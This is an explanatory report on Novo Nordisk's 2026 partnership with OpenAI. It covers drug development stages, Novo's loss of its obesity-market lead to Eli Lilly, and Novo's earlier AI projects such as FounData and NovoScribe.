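# Novo Nordisk's partnership with OpenAI on drug development

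## How a medicine is developed and what language models can do in that work

On 14 April 2026 the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk announced that it would use AI models from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, across its whole business, from drug discovery to manufacturing and sales. Novo Nordisk dates from 1923. It has its roots in insulin and diabetes care and has since moved into obesity and other chronic diseases, according to World Health Summit's *Novo Nordisk*. In September 2026 it shortened its everyday name to Novo but kept Novo Nordisk A/S as its legal name, according to a Reuters story carried by KSL, *Novo Nordisk rebrands as 'Novo', announces cultural reset* (2026).

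Novo's best-known product is semaglutide, which it sells as Ozempic for diabetes and as Wegovy for obesity. Semaglutide is a GLP-1 drug, which means it imitates GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal, and so lowers blood sugar and appetite. Both brands began as weekly injections, and Novo Nordisk (2026) now also lists a Wegovy pill among its semaglutide medicines. The American company Eli Lilly sells a competing drug, tirzepatide (Mounjaro for diabetes, Zepbound for obesity), which acts on the receptors for GLP-1 and a second gut hormone. How much AI can do for either company depends on which steps between a first idea and a medicine in a pharmacy take the most time.

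### From a target to a factory

Development starts with a target, the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that the drug should act on. Semaglutide's target is the GLP-1 receptor, a protein on the surface of cells that the natural hormone GLP-1 switches on. *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation* describes how researchers look for genetic or biochemical evidence that ties a molecule to a disease. They must then validate the target by confirming that changing its activity affects the disease. A mistake here is expensive because it can go unnoticed for years, until patients take a drug that works as its chemists intended but fail to get better.

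Once researchers have chosen a target, chemists look for "hits", compounds that bind to it. They test large collections of molecules, but these are a tiny fraction of the molecules that are possible. *Machine Learning for RNA-Targeting Drug Design* puts the number of drug-like molecules of up to 30 atoms at between 10^20 and 10^24. A laboratory that tested a million a day would need more than 200 billion years to get through the lower figure. The chemists then improve the best hits in rounds, each time designing, making and testing a variant and using the result to design the next. A good compound binds tightly to its target and to little else, dissolves, reaches the right tissue, stays in the body long enough and does no harm. Natural GLP-1 does not stay in the body long enough, because the body breaks it down within minutes. Semaglutide is an altered version that lasts for about a week.

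The Scientist's *Understanding the Drug Development Process* gives about six years for this discovery work, counted from when researchers have their target. The search for the target takes additional time, which is hard to measure because researchers don't file anything with a regulator when they begin it.

The result is a drug candidate, the compound that the company takes forward into formal safety testing. In this preclinical stage, researchers give it to animals to find out which doses do harm. The candidate moves forward if the dose expected to work is far enough below the dose that poisons. This stage takes two to three years according to *The Scientist*, and the Congressional Budget Office's *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* cites an average of about 31 months. Before the first human trial in the United States, the company must send its animal data, manufacturing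 information and study plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator. The agency then has 30 days to object, according to *Step 3*, its guide to clinical research.

Phase 1 trials mainly test safety. Researchers give the drug to 20 to 100 people, usually healthy volunteers, to learn how much the body tolerates and what the side effects are. For cancer drugs, the participants are patients. In Phase 2, researchers give the drug to as many as several hundred people who have the disease, to find the first signs of an effect and settle the dose. *Trained Immunity*, a roadmap for drug researchers, marks two decisions in this phase: proof of concept, when patients first show a clinical effect, and the commitment to Phase 3, once the company knows the right dose.

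Phase 3 has to show that the drug works by comparing it with a placebo or an existing treatment, typically in 300 to 3,000 patients. Patients get better or worse for many reasons, so the trial must be large enough to separate the drug's effect from the others. The Congressional Budget Office notes that a smaller expected effect requires more patients. Under the standard formula, detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many.

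For drugs that succeeded between 2011 and 2020, *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports 2.3 years for Phase 1, 3.6 for Phase 2 and 3.3 for Phase 3, followed by 1.3 years for the regulator's review. *The Scientist* gives a shorter review time of six to 12 months. Approval depends on whether the data show that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and the FDA wants adequate data from two large controlled trials before a company applies. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that about 12 percent of drugs that enter human trials are approved.

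Manufacturing comes last in most diagrams of drug development but starts early, because the FDA asks for manufacturing information before anyone takes the drug. Companies design the production process while the trials run, so this stage has no typical length of its own. The process must produce the same molecule at the same purity in every batch, and in the quantity patients need. Oritavancin, an antibiotic for skin infections, shows how difficult this can be. It took 223 months, more than 18 years, to reach European authorisation, according to *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases*. Its developers had to change the production process several times, though this was not the only setback, as an earlier applicant had withdrawn its application after filing in 2008.

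### Ten to fifteen years

Developing a medicine takes "roughly 10 to 15 years" from the discovery of a target to US approval, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), which announced the company's model series for biology. Fierce Biotech's *OpenAI launches biotech-specific AI model dubbed GPT-Rosalind* attributes the range to PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade association, which defends its members' prices and so has a reason to stress how long their work takes. However, *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2019), from the US government's independent auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), also says that companies spend 10 to 15 years bringing a drug to market. Recent scholarly papers, such as *Quantum computing applications in drug discovery*, give the same range, but this agreement does not show that the range has been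 measured more than once.

Adding up the stages is a better check. The Scientist's figures add up to 12.5 to 17 years, excluding the search for a target. The Congressional Budget Office's source and *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* both give a total of 10.5 years, but the first counts from the start of animal testing and the second from the start of Phase 1. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* also cites a study with a median of 8.3 years for clinical development, so the estimate depends a good deal on which drugs are studied.

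The newest figures for clinical development are at the long end. *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026), by IQVIA, a company that runs trials and sells data to drugmakers, reports a median of 10 years in 2025. In Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), Brian O'Dwyer, an IQVIA executive, gives the earlier values as 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024. Adding six years of discovery and two or three of animal tests to IQVIA's 10 gives a total of 18 or 19 years. This total is rough because it combines averages and medians from different samples, but it suggests that 10 to 15 years is not an exaggeration for a drug developed from scratch.

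Individual drugs can differ widely from these figures. The middle half of medicines and vaccines for infectious diseases took between 4.4 and 12.3 years in clinical development, and two COVID-19 vaccines took eight months. In a sample of 10 cancer drugs that the Congressional Budget Office cites, the median from discovery to approval was 7.3 years.

A single Phase 1 study takes several months, according to the FDA, yet the phase as a whole takes more than two years. Phases last this long partly because each can contain several studies, and partly because recruitment takes time. O'Dwyer reports that enrolment took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. Companies also need time between trials, which the industry calls "white space", to analyse one study, decide whether to go on and prepare the next.

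### Language models, agents and specialised models

A language model is an AI system that learns to predict text. Its developers have it predict each next token (a unit about the length of a short word) in an enormous body of text, and adjust its internal numbers to improve the predictions. Further training enables it to answer questions, write computer code and reason through a problem in steps. It still produces one token at a time, adding each to the text before computing the next, and developers measure its work and set its price in tokens.

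On its own, a language model only produces text. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools. A program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a search engine for scientific papers or a gene database. The model writes a request to one of the tools, the program runs the request and adds the result to the text, and the model then chooses the next step. This loop can go on for hours. A language model analyses gene data in the same way, by writing statistical code, running it, reading the output and correcting the code. OpenAI offers biologists a package that connects its models to more than 50 databases and tools, for tasks such as reviewing literature, searching sequences and looking up protein structures.

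Biologists had useful AI before ChatGPT was released in 2022. The GAO found machine learning in use from drug discovery to clinical trials in 2019. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. It learned to do this from protein structures that laboratories had already measured. It outputs coordinates and cannot summarise a paper or write a trial plan. *Machine Learning for RNA-Targeting Drug Design* lists other specialised models, which predict where on a target a compound could attach, in what position it would sit there, and how strongly it would bind. GAO's *Could AI Help Create New Medicines* mentions models that predict toxicity before a drug reaches people.

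Drug companies mean different things by "AI". Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, found that among AI-assisted drug programmes in small companies, the largest group used AI to design a molecule, typically against a known target. Fewer used it to find the target. Language models can also work with specialised models. An agent built on a language model could search the literature on a gene, fetch the protein's sequence, choose and run tools that predict the protein's structure and binding, and write up the results for a chemist. Either kind of model can be wrong, and a language model's false statements read as smoothly as its true ones, so the chemist still has to check the results.

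### Which work a model can take over

| Stage | A task for a language model | What it cannot replace |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Reading the literature and analysing gene data for links to a disease | Experiments that confirm the link |
| Finding and improving a compound | Planning the next round of experiments | Making the compounds and measuring how they bind |
| Animal tests | Drafting the application to begin human trials | Giving the drug to animals and examining them |
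| Phase 1 | Drafting the study plan | Watching volunteers for side effects |
| Phase 2 | Writing code to compare the results of different doses | The patients' actual response to each dose |
| Phase 3 | Searching medical records for suitable patients | The months or years of treatment and follow-up |
| Approval | Checking that figures agree across the application | The trial data and the regulator's judgement |
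| Manufacture | Searching production records for the cause of a fault | Producing and testing physical batches |

OpenAI lists the tasks in the first two rows among the uses of its biology models, and O'Dwyer describes the search for patients as a job for AI. Most of the other tasks are ordinary office work with long documents, which drug development involves a lot of.

The steps in the right-hand column take up most of the time. If a study plan calls for a year of treatment, the last patient to enrol finishes a year after enrolling, however fast the company's software is. Discovery is easier to speed up, but even there the gain is limited. If AI halved the six years The Scientist gives for discovery, it would save three years out of 12.5 to 17, or about a fifth.

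O'Dwyer thinks AI could help more in the later stages than this suggests. He argues that it could shorten the gaps between trials by helping companies decide earlier and prepare the next study sooner. This is plausible because those delays come from people and paperwork rather than biology. However, his employer sells such services.

OpenAI argues instead that better work at the start "compounds" later, because a well-chosen target gives every subsequent step a better chance. This could matter more than speed because failures are expensive. In one sample that the Congressional Budget Office describes, companies spent about $375 million on the trials of a drug that completed all three phases, but $1,065 million on trials for every drug that won approval. The difference, $690 million, went on candidates that failed or that companies set aside. A model that helped a company avoid some of those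 failures would be worth a lot even if no trial ended sooner. But it would take a long time to find out whether the model had helped, because the first real test of a target comes in Phase 2, and on the figures above a project that begins with a new target needs about a decade to get there.

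## How Novo lost its lead to Eli Lilly, 2021 to April 2026

Novo signed with OpenAI after losing its lead in the obesity market, which it had largely created. In 2023 it was the most valuable company in Europe, according to Dow Jones' *How Ozempic's Maker Lost Its Grip on the Obesity Market It Created* (2025). By the end of 2025, Lilly's drugs made up about six in ten US prescriptions for this kind of medicine, and Novo's shares had fallen 48 percent in a year.

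### Wegovy's launch and the shortages

The FDA approved Wegovy for weight loss in June 2021. Novo had planned modest production because its earlier weight-loss drug, Saxenda, had sold modestly. Doctors were sceptical of Saxenda, and many American health plans didn't pay for weight-loss drugs. Within five weeks, doctors were prescribing Wegovy at a higher rate than Saxenda had reached in five years. Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, then Novo's chief executive, later recalled thinking that the surge came from patients who had been waiting for the drug and that demand would soon return to normal.

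In December 2021, Novo Nordisk (2021) announced that a contractor filling syringes for the US market had stopped work over problems with manufacturing standards, and that few new patients would be able to start Wegovy in the first half of 2022. The contractor was Catalent, and the FDA had inspected its Brussels plant that October, according to Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk's obesity sales swell despite Wegovy manufacturing woes*.

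Novo responded by limiting demand. Its sales representatives asked doctors not to start new patients, and the company withheld the low starter doses. Patients begin on a low dose and increase it over months, so withholding those doses kept new patients out while existing patients could continue. The FDA put Wegovy on its shortage list in March 2022 and Ozempic in August 2022, and declared both shortages over on 21 February 2025 (FDA, *Declaratory Order*, 2025).

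Lilly ran short of tirzepatide too but recovered faster. ConscienHealth's *From Farsighted to Flailing as the Obesity Market Advances* (2025) contrasts Lilly's chief executive, who called the shortage an "all hands on deck" emergency, with Novo's, who could not say when Novo's shortage would end. The contrast is a little unfair to Novo, which did spend heavily. Its yearly investment in plant and equipment rose from DKK 6.3 billion in 2021 to DKK 60.1 billion in 2025, according to its 2025 annual report. In 2024 the foundation that controls Novo arranged to buy Catalent for about $16 billion, and Novo took over three of Catalent's factories. But most of this spending came after the first two years of shortage.

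### Tirzepatide against semaglutide

Lilly launched tirzepatide as Mounjaro in 2022 and as Zepbound in 2023, while Novo was still rationing supply. Early trials suggested tirzepatide caused more weight loss than semaglutide, but comparing separate trials is unreliable because their participants differ. SURMOUNT-5 compared the two drugs directly.

The trial randomly assigned 751 adults with obesity but without diabetes to tirzepatide or semaglutide at 32 sites in the United States and Puerto Rico, according to the American College of Cardiology's *SURMOUNT-5* (2025). Participants took weekly injections at the highest dose they could tolerate, either 10 or 15 mg of tirzepatide or 1.7 or 2.4 mg of semaglutide. Weill Cornell Medicine's *Head-to-Head Trial Compares Weight Loss Drugs* reports that after 72 weeks the tirzepatide group had lost 20.2 percent of their body weight, about 50 pounds,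 and the semaglutide group 13.7 percent, about 33 pounds.

There are two reasons for caution. *Tirzepatide as Compared with Semaglutide for the Treatment of Obesity* (Aronne, Horn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial was open-label, meaning that participants and doctors knew who was taking which drug. People who know they have the drug with the weaker reputation may give up sooner. Lilly also paid for the study. However, Novo's own trials also point to greater weight loss on tirzepatide. People on semaglutide lost 14.9 percent of their weight in 68 weeks in one trial, and people on tirzepatide lost 23.6 percent in 84 weeks in another.

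Novo has argued that weight loss is not the only thing that matters. Its annual report cites STEER, a study of patient records in which people with heart disease on Wegovy had a 57 percent lower risk of heart attack, stroke or death than people on tirzepatide. The study did not assign patients to a drug at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start, and the result is much weaker evidence than a randomized trial would provide. It also did little for Novo's sales. The analyst Michael Nedelcovych said in Axios' *How Eli Lilly became the new king of the anti-obesity drug market* (2025) that "the better drugs won" and that only the speed had surprised him.

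### CagriSema, the intended successor

Novo developed CagriSema, a weekly injection of semaglutide and cagrilintide, to compete with tirzepatide. Cagrilintide is a long-acting version of amylin, a hormone that reduces hunger. Novo had told investors to expect weight loss of at least 25 percent, according to HCPLive's *CagriSema Achieves 22.7% Weight Loss in Phase 3 REDEFINE 1 Trial*.

The first large result, from REDEFINE 1, came on 20 December 2024. The trial ran for 68 weeks in 3,417 people who had obesity, or were overweight with a related illness. Novo Nordisk's *CagriSema demonstrates superior weight loss in adults with obesity or overweight* (2024) gives each result in two forms. One estimates the weight loss if everyone had kept to the treatment, and the other counts everyone, whether or not they did.

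| Treatment in REDEFINE 1 | If everyone had kept to it | Counting everyone |
|---|---|---|
| CagriSema | 22.7% | 20.4% |
| Semaglutide alone | 16.1% | 14.9% |
| Cagrilintide alone | 11.8% | 11.5% |
| Placebo | 2.3% | 3.0% |

By normal standards this was a success, since the combination clearly beat both of its parts. But among all participants, it beat semaglutide by 5.5 percentage points, and tirzepatide would beat semaglutide by 6.5 in SURMOUNT-5. Novo's shares fell more than 20 percent in a day, wiping out nearly $100 billion in market value.

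The trial let patients adjust their dose, and only 57.3 percent of those on CagriSema were taking the top dose at the end, against 70.2 percent of those on semaglutide alone. Side effects may have held the others back, in which case more CagriSema would not have helped them. But if they or their doctors were content with the weight already lost, the drug may be capable of more than the trial showed. Novo thought the drug could do more and planned further trials. In March 2025 it reported that CagriSema had also produced more weight loss than a placebo in REDEFINE 2, a trial of 1,206 people with type 2 diabetes (Novo Nordisk, *CagriSema demonstrates superior weight loss in adults with obesity or overweight*, 2025). Novo applied for US approval that December.

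REDEFINE 4, which compared CagriSema directly with tirzepatide, was the trial that mattered commercially. Novo had described it in 2024 as a 72-week trial, but the final version ran for 84 weeks. It was open-label and included 809 people with obesity, who weighed 114.2 kg on average. It was designed only to show "non-inferiority", meaning that CagriSema was not worse than tirzepatide by more than a margin fixed in advance.

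CagriSema failed to match tirzepatide. According to Novo Nordisk's announcement of the result (2026), participants would have lost 23.0 percent of their weight with CagriSema and 25.5 percent with tirzepatide if everyone had kept to the treatment. Counting everyone, whether or not they kept to it, the losses were 20.2 and 23.6 percent, a difference of nearly 4 kg for the average participant. Novo had run this trial itself, so Lilly's funding could not explain the result.

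Novo announced the result on 23 February 2026, seven weeks before the OpenAI deal. According to BioCentury's *CagriSema's commercial prospects dim further after head-to-head miss* (2026), it complicated the planned launch and delayed Novo's hopes of having the best drug on the market. Novo still expected an FDA decision on CagriSema by late 2026. It planned to start a higher-dose trial in the second half of that year and expected results from REDEFINE 11, a further trial of the drug's full effect, in the first half of 2027. Lilly already had a stronger drug, retatrutide, in late trials. It imitates three hormones, and people in its first successful Phase 3 trial lost up to 71.2 pounds on average, according to Eli Lilly's *Lilly reports fourth-quarter 2025 financial results and provides 2026 guidance* (2026).

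### Copies, a new chief executive and lower prices

The shortages had also created cheaper competition for Novo. US law lets certain pharmacies make what is essentially a copy of an approved drug while it is in short supply, a practice called compounding. Telehealth companies sold compounded semaglutide for far less than Novo's list price. These copies made up 30 percent of US obesity prescriptions in 2025, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Novo Nordisk v Eli Lilly*, a university digest of an article in *The Economist*. The figure is probably rough, because compounders' sales are hard to track.

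When the shortage ended, the FDA gave pharmacies until 22 April 2025 to stop making copies of semaglutide, and larger outsourcing facilities until 22 May, according to NCPA's *Semaglutide shortage is over, FDA says; grants discretion for compounding pharmacies* (2025). Copies stayed on the market, and Novo was still suing sellers when it published its annual report in early 2026.

Novo had cut its 2025 forecast twice by August, according to S&P Global's *Eli Lilly set to leapfrog Novo Nordisk in weight-loss drug race* (2025), and Bloomberg's *How Novo Nordisk Is Aiming for a Weight-Loss Recovery* (2025) reported a fourth cut in early November. The foundation had already lost patience and forced Jørgensen out in May. Mike Doustdar, who had run Novo's business outside the United States, replaced him that summer. Doustdar cut about 9,000 jobs, narrowed the company's strategy to obesity and diabetes,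 and merged the research and development departments to move drugs from the laboratory into trials faster.

Novo also cut its prices. Wegovy's US list price was roughly $1,000 a month, more than many people without insurance could afford. Lilly had opened an online service for such patients in January 2024, and Novo followed with its own in March 2025. That spring Novo offered Wegovy for $499 a month to people paying themselves, and CVS, which manages drug benefits for many American health plans, agreed to make Wegovy its preferred weight-loss drug from July, as PharmaVoice reported. In November Novo lowered the self-pay price to $349, with the first two doses at $199 for new patients until the end of March 2026. Lilly cut its self-pay prices in December, to between $299 and $449 depending on the dose, according to Close Concerns' *Lilly 4Q25*. Both companies also agreed lower prices with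 the US government.

Novo's one clear success was the Wegovy pill, the first GLP-1 pill for weight loss, which the FDA approved on 22 December 2025 and Novo launched on 5 January 2026. Novo Nordisk (2026) reported that within three weeks doctors were writing about 50,000 prescriptions a week, mostly for the starter dose and for patients paying out of pocket. The FDA did not approve Lilly's rival pill, Foundayo, until 1 April. Novo's head start may not last, because patients must fast for at least half an hour around each dose of its pill but not Lilly's.

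Even with the pill, Novo Nordisk (2026) forecast on 3 February that sales and operating profit would each fall by 5 to 13 percent in 2026. The forecast assumes constant exchange rates and excludes a one-off gain of $4.2 billion from money Novo had set aside for US rebates. Novo expected to sell more medicine but earn less for it, because of the agreement with the US government, stronger competition and the end of semaglutide's patent in some countries. A day later, Lilly forecast revenue of $80 billion to $83 billion, a rise of 23 to 27 percent.

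### Who led, and by which measure

Both companies could claim to lead the market in early 2026, because they counted different things.

| Period | What the figure measures | Lilly | Novo |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | US prescriptions for diabetes and obesity | 45% | not given |
| January to March 2025 | The same, as far as can be told | 53% | not given |
| July to September 2025 | US prescriptions for diabetes and obesity | 58% | not given |
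| October to December 2025 | US prescriptions for diabetes and obesity | 61% | not given |
| October to December 2025 | US prescriptions for obesity only | 65% | not given |
| Year to November 2025 | World volume of GLP-1 drugs | not given | about 43% |
| Year to November 2025 | World volume of branded GLP-1 obesity drugs | not given | 59.6% |
| Year to November 2025 | World sales of GLP-1 drugs for diabetes | not given | 45.8% |
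| January to March 2026 | US market for diabetes and obesity, probably prescriptions | just over 60% | 39.4% |
| January to March 2026 | Sales outside the US | 53.2% | 46.8% |

Close Concerns and PharmaVoice reported the US prescription figures for 2024 and 2025 from Lilly's results presentations, and BioPharma Dive reported the 2026 figures from Lilly. Novo's and Lilly's prescription shares for early 2026 add up to about 100 percent, so the figures leave out compounded copies.

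Novo's strongest figure, its 59.6 percent share of obesity drugs worldwide, overstates its position. Novo's annual report acknowledges that outside the United States, the data company IQVIA counts all of Lilly's tirzepatide as a diabetes drug, even where doctors prescribe it for weight loss. US prescription data is a better guide to the rivalry because it tracks one measure over time in the largest market.

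Novo lost share in a fast-growing market, even though its own sales more than doubled between 2021 and 2025. It had aimed for more than DKK 25 billion in obesity sales in 2025 and reached DKK 82 billion.

### Which of the causes AI could affect

Novo's supply shortage hurt it early on by giving Lilly time to catch up and compounders a legal opening. But the shortage cannot fully explain Lilly's later gains. Lilly took the lead in the same quarter that the FDA declared the semaglutide shortage over, and gained another eight percentage points by the end of 2025, when Novo could fill its orders and most copies had become illegal. Some of that gain may be a delayed effect of the shortage, since patients tend to stay on the drug they started with, but the simplest explanation is that doctors and patients preferred the drug that produced more weight loss.

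AI could probably have done little about the shortage. A forecasting model trained on Saxenda's sales might well have underestimated demand, as Novo's planners did, because no weight-loss drug had sold like Wegovy. Once the demand was obvious, Novo needed more sterile filling lines, which software can't replace. Software can schedule production and help engineers find out why a batch failed, which might somewhat increase output from existing plants.

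The weakness in the trials is harder to fix because it lies in the drugs themselves. Semaglutide acts on one receptor, and software cannot change that. AI could help Novo choose or design a better successor. That process has room for improvement, since semaglutide was the 217th compound its chemists made in a seven-year project. AI could also help design trials. REDEFINE 1 left open how well CagriSema works at full dose, and REDEFINE 11 will report more than two years later. Simulating different dosing rules beforehand might have led Novo to a trial that settled the question the first time, though it would not have made the drug stronger. *Novo to partner with Anthropic on drug discovery efforts* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that drug companies already use AI more for trial design and office work than for discovering drugs.

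AI can do little to change Novo's prices, which depend largely on governments, patents and competition from Lilly, though cheaper research or production would help Novo live with lower prices. Falling prices also do not explain why Novo fell behind, since Lilly's US prices fell by 7 percent in the last quarter of 2025 while its US sales volume rose by 50 percent.

Novo's stated reason for the deal was to become faster at everything from drug development to production planning, according to Bloomberg's *Novo Taps OpenAI to Speed Development of New Obesity Drugs* (2026). There is little evidence that slow research lost Novo its lead. It had the first modern weight-loss injection and the first pill, and CagriSema's main problem was that it was weaker than a drug already on sale. Novo was slower at selling, and opened its online service 14 months after Lilly's, but AI would not have changed the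 decision to wait. A spokeswoman told Dow Jones that Novo had wanted to end the shortage first.

Faster research could still matter in Novo's later competition with Lilly, but a drug that its chemists began work on in 2026 would reach pharmacies around 2040, based on The Scientist's timings. Until then, AI can affect the rivalry only by changing how Novo tests, makes and sells the drugs it already has.

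## Novo's use of AI before the OpenAI deal

Novo had been investing in AI for about five years when it signed with OpenAI, which was already one of its suppliers. It set up a central AI team in 2021 and by 2023 had increased its spending on graphics processors, the chips that most AI models run on, according to Computer Weekly's *Novo Nordisk partners with OpenAI to AI-power drug development*. It also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its employees had NNGPT, an internal assistant similar to ChatGPT. IntuitionLabs' *Novo Nordisk OpenAI partnership* puts the number of users at about 17,000, nearly a quarter of the workforce that Novo reported in January 2025. The user count is uncertain, since IntuitionLabs is a vendor and took it from LinkedIn.

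Novo's AI projects for discovering drugs were still mostly at an early stage in April 2026. It had got much further with a tool for writing trial reports, which it had been using since at least 2024.

### Gefion and the Nvidia agreement

Gefion, a Danish supercomputer with 1,528 Nvidia H100 chips, started up in October 2024. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls Novo, paid for most of it. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Denmark’s first AI supercomputer is now operational* puts the Foundation's share of the initial costs at about DKK 600 million. The Export and Investment Fund of Denmark (EIFO), a state fund, added DKK 100 million and received 15 percent of the Danish Centre for AI Innovation (DCAI), a new company that owns and runs the machine. Together, the two sums equal little more than 1 percent of what Novo spent on plant and equipment in 2025.

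Novo does not own Gefion, even if GZERO Media's *How Ozempic is funding an AI supercomputer* is right to trace the money back to Novo's drugs. The six projects that DCAI chose for the pilot phase came from two universities, two start-ups and the Danish weather service, and none came from Novo. In June 2025, Novo signed up as a customer for several years. Fierce Biotech's *'The opportunities are immense'* pointed out that the announcement did not specify whether Novo would pay.

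In November 2026 the Danish IT company Netcompany bought a stake in DCAI in a funding round, according to Tech.eu's *Denmark backs sovereign AI ambitions with €67M investment in Gefion operator DCAI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Netcompany Agrees to Invest DKK 325 Million in Gefion Operator* (2026) reported that the Foundation would keep 52.6 percent and that EIFO and Netcompany would each hold 23.7 percent. By then Gefion was close to full capacity, with users in defence, health care and research.

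Novo needs a supercomputer if it wants to train its own models on biological data. It wouldn't need one just to use a finished language model, which it could rent over the internet. In DCAI's *Novo Nordisk selects Gefion AI Supercomputer to advance drug discovery*, Lars Fogh Iversen, a senior vice president at Novo, said the company intended to use Gefion for protein engineering and biological models, but added, "We are still learning." Protein engineering means changing a protein's building blocks to change how it behaves. Novo's chemists did something similar when they altered GLP-1 to make semaglutide. A model trained on measurements of earlier variants could suggest which changes to try next, though chemists would still have to make and test each variant. DCAI's chief executive hoped to shorten drug development by months, a modest aim given that it takes more than ten years.

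Novo announced an agreement with Nvidia in the same month. The two companies wanted to create customised models and agents for early research and clinical development, according to Indian Pharma Post's *NVIDIA partners with Novo Nordisk and DCAI to advance drug discovery* (2025). Nvidia would mainly contribute software, including BioNeMo, a collection of AI models and tools for drug discovery, and Omniverse, which simulates physical spaces and can be used to train robots. pharmaphorum's *Novo Nordisk teams up with NVIDIA on AI models* describes research programmes on single-cell models, molecule design and biomedical language models. These were all plans, announced only ten months before the OpenAI deal.

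### Valo Health and Ligand-AI

In September 2023 Novo also agreed to pay Valo Health, an American company, to look for drugs with AI. Valo searches large sets of patient records for new drug targets, tests those targets in laboratory models made from human tissue, and designs compounds with AI. Novo licensed three heart disease programmes that Valo had already started, and the two companies agreed to develop up to 11 in total. In January 2025 they raised the limit to 20 and added obesity and type 2 diabetes.

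| | September 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of programmes | 11 | 20 |
| Upfront and near-term payments | $60 million | $190 million |
| Possible later milestone payments | $2.7 billion | about $4.6 billion |

The figures come from Novo Nordisk (2023) and Novo Nordisk (2025). Novo pays a milestone only when a programme reaches an agreed stage, so Valo will receive almost none of the billions if every programme fails early. The near-term sum in the 2025 agreement is about 4 percent of the possible total, and it includes an investment in Valo's shares and a milestone that Valo might miss.

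Novo had seen a year of Valo's work before it tripled the near-term payments, which is some evidence that its scientists liked the results. In January 2025, Novo reported "several novel targets" and a number of preclinical programmes, none of which had reached Phase 2, the first real test of a target.

Novo is one of 18 partners, along with Pfizer and AstraZeneca, in Ligand-AI, a research project for the public benefit that began in January 2026. A ligand is a molecule that binds to a protein, and AI models that predict binding need many measured examples to learn from. Too few such measurements are public, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. The partners plan to test molecules against thousands of proteins over five years and publish the data. They hope to find starting points for drugs against more than 500 human proteins. The budget is more than €60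 million, according to Structural Genomics Consortium's *IHI Project LIGAND-AI Launches to Advance Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Driven Drug Discovery* (2026).

Novo's rivals can use the same data, so Ligand-AI is unlikely to give Novo an advantage over Lilly, but it may help Novo catch up. Both Ligand-AI and the Valo programmes deal with small molecules, the kind of compound found in most pills. Novo built its business on much larger molecules, such as insulin and semaglutide, while Lilly's new weight-loss pill, Foundayo, is a small molecule.

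### FounData, the store of past trials

Novo has run trials for decades and pools their results, which no AI supplier can sell it, in a system called FounData. Trials from different years often record the same thing in different ways, for instance under different names or in different units, so Novo first had to convert the data to common standards. Healthcare Digital's *Microsoft & Novo Nordisk* puts FounData's size at more than 200,000 patient-years, where one patient-year is one person followed for a year. That is about 45 times as much as REDEFINE 1, the large CagriSema trial, would have produced if every participant had stayed to the end.

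Accounts differ on how complete the store is. Computer Weekly reports that it holds the data from all completed trials. Ibrahim Kamstrup-Akkaoui, a Novo vice president whom Fattorini interviewed for *Pharmaceutical Technology* after the OpenAI deal, said only that "a good number" of past trials were in it. His account is probably more accurate, since he works with the data.

Novo Nordisk's *NNRCO data privacy notice* (2025) lists ways the company may reuse trial data. Novo may use data from old trials to decide which patients a new trial should admit, or to model how a disease develops. It may also use patients from an earlier trial as part of the comparison group in a new one, so that fewer people have to take a placebo. This last use has the same weakness as the STEER study of heart disease, because patients are not randomly assigned to the two groups.

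Novo worked with Microsoft to build an agent that lets scientists query FounData in ordinary language. The agent writes statistical code, runs it on the trial data and returns an analysis, which a statistician or another expert checks before it influences a major decision. Previously, scientists had to wait for a specialist to do the analysis. Answers now take minutes instead of weeks, according to Healthcare Digital. Sid Prabhu, who leads the work at Novo, said his team used to have time for five to ten strong ideas a quarter and could now evaluate more than 50.

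Evaluating more ideas can produce more false leads as well as more good ones, so the expert checks matter more as the number of questions grows. If a team tests 50 wrong ideas and accepts any result that chance would produce less than one time in 20, it should expect two or three to look right. With five wrong ideas, it would usually see none. Novo has not published how many of the agent's findings later held up. It is also unclear whether scientists were using the agent by April 2026, because Healthcare Digital's article appeared around June.

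Kamstrup-Akkaoui hoped that Novo would eventually simulate a trial on a computer before running it. A simulation would have been useful for REDEFINE 1, in which many patients stayed below the top dose of CagriSema. He also expected FounData to help Novo design future trials, and said that AI was "already showing some benefits".

### How NovoScribe writes a trial report

After a trial, the company has to write a clinical study report on how it ran the trial and what it found. The report can be 300 pages long, and regulators expect one for each relevant trial when a company applies for approval. Much of the text barely changes from one trial to the next, so NovoScribe reuses wording that people have already approved.

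Novo's staff first broke the text of such reports into short standard passages, or "snippets", and put them in a database from the American company MongoDB. The database has to search by meaning, since two writers may describe the same thing in different words. Software therefore converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. To find text for part of a report, NovoScribe converts the request into a vector too and fetches the passages with the closest vectors.

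A language model then receives these passages and the details of the new trial, and writes a version that fits. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation. It makes errors less likely because the model can use the approved wording instead of relying on what it learned in training. Novo uses Anthropic's Claude models, which it runs through Amazon Bedrock, a service that rents out models from several developers. Novo's team of 11 also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build the system, according to Anthropic's *Novo Nordisk accelerates clinical documentation and drug development with Claude*. Novo had therefore been using Anthropic's models well before the two companies announced a wider research collaboration in September 2026, described in Novo Nordisk's *Novo and Anthropic will collaborate to advance drug discovery with Claude* (2026).

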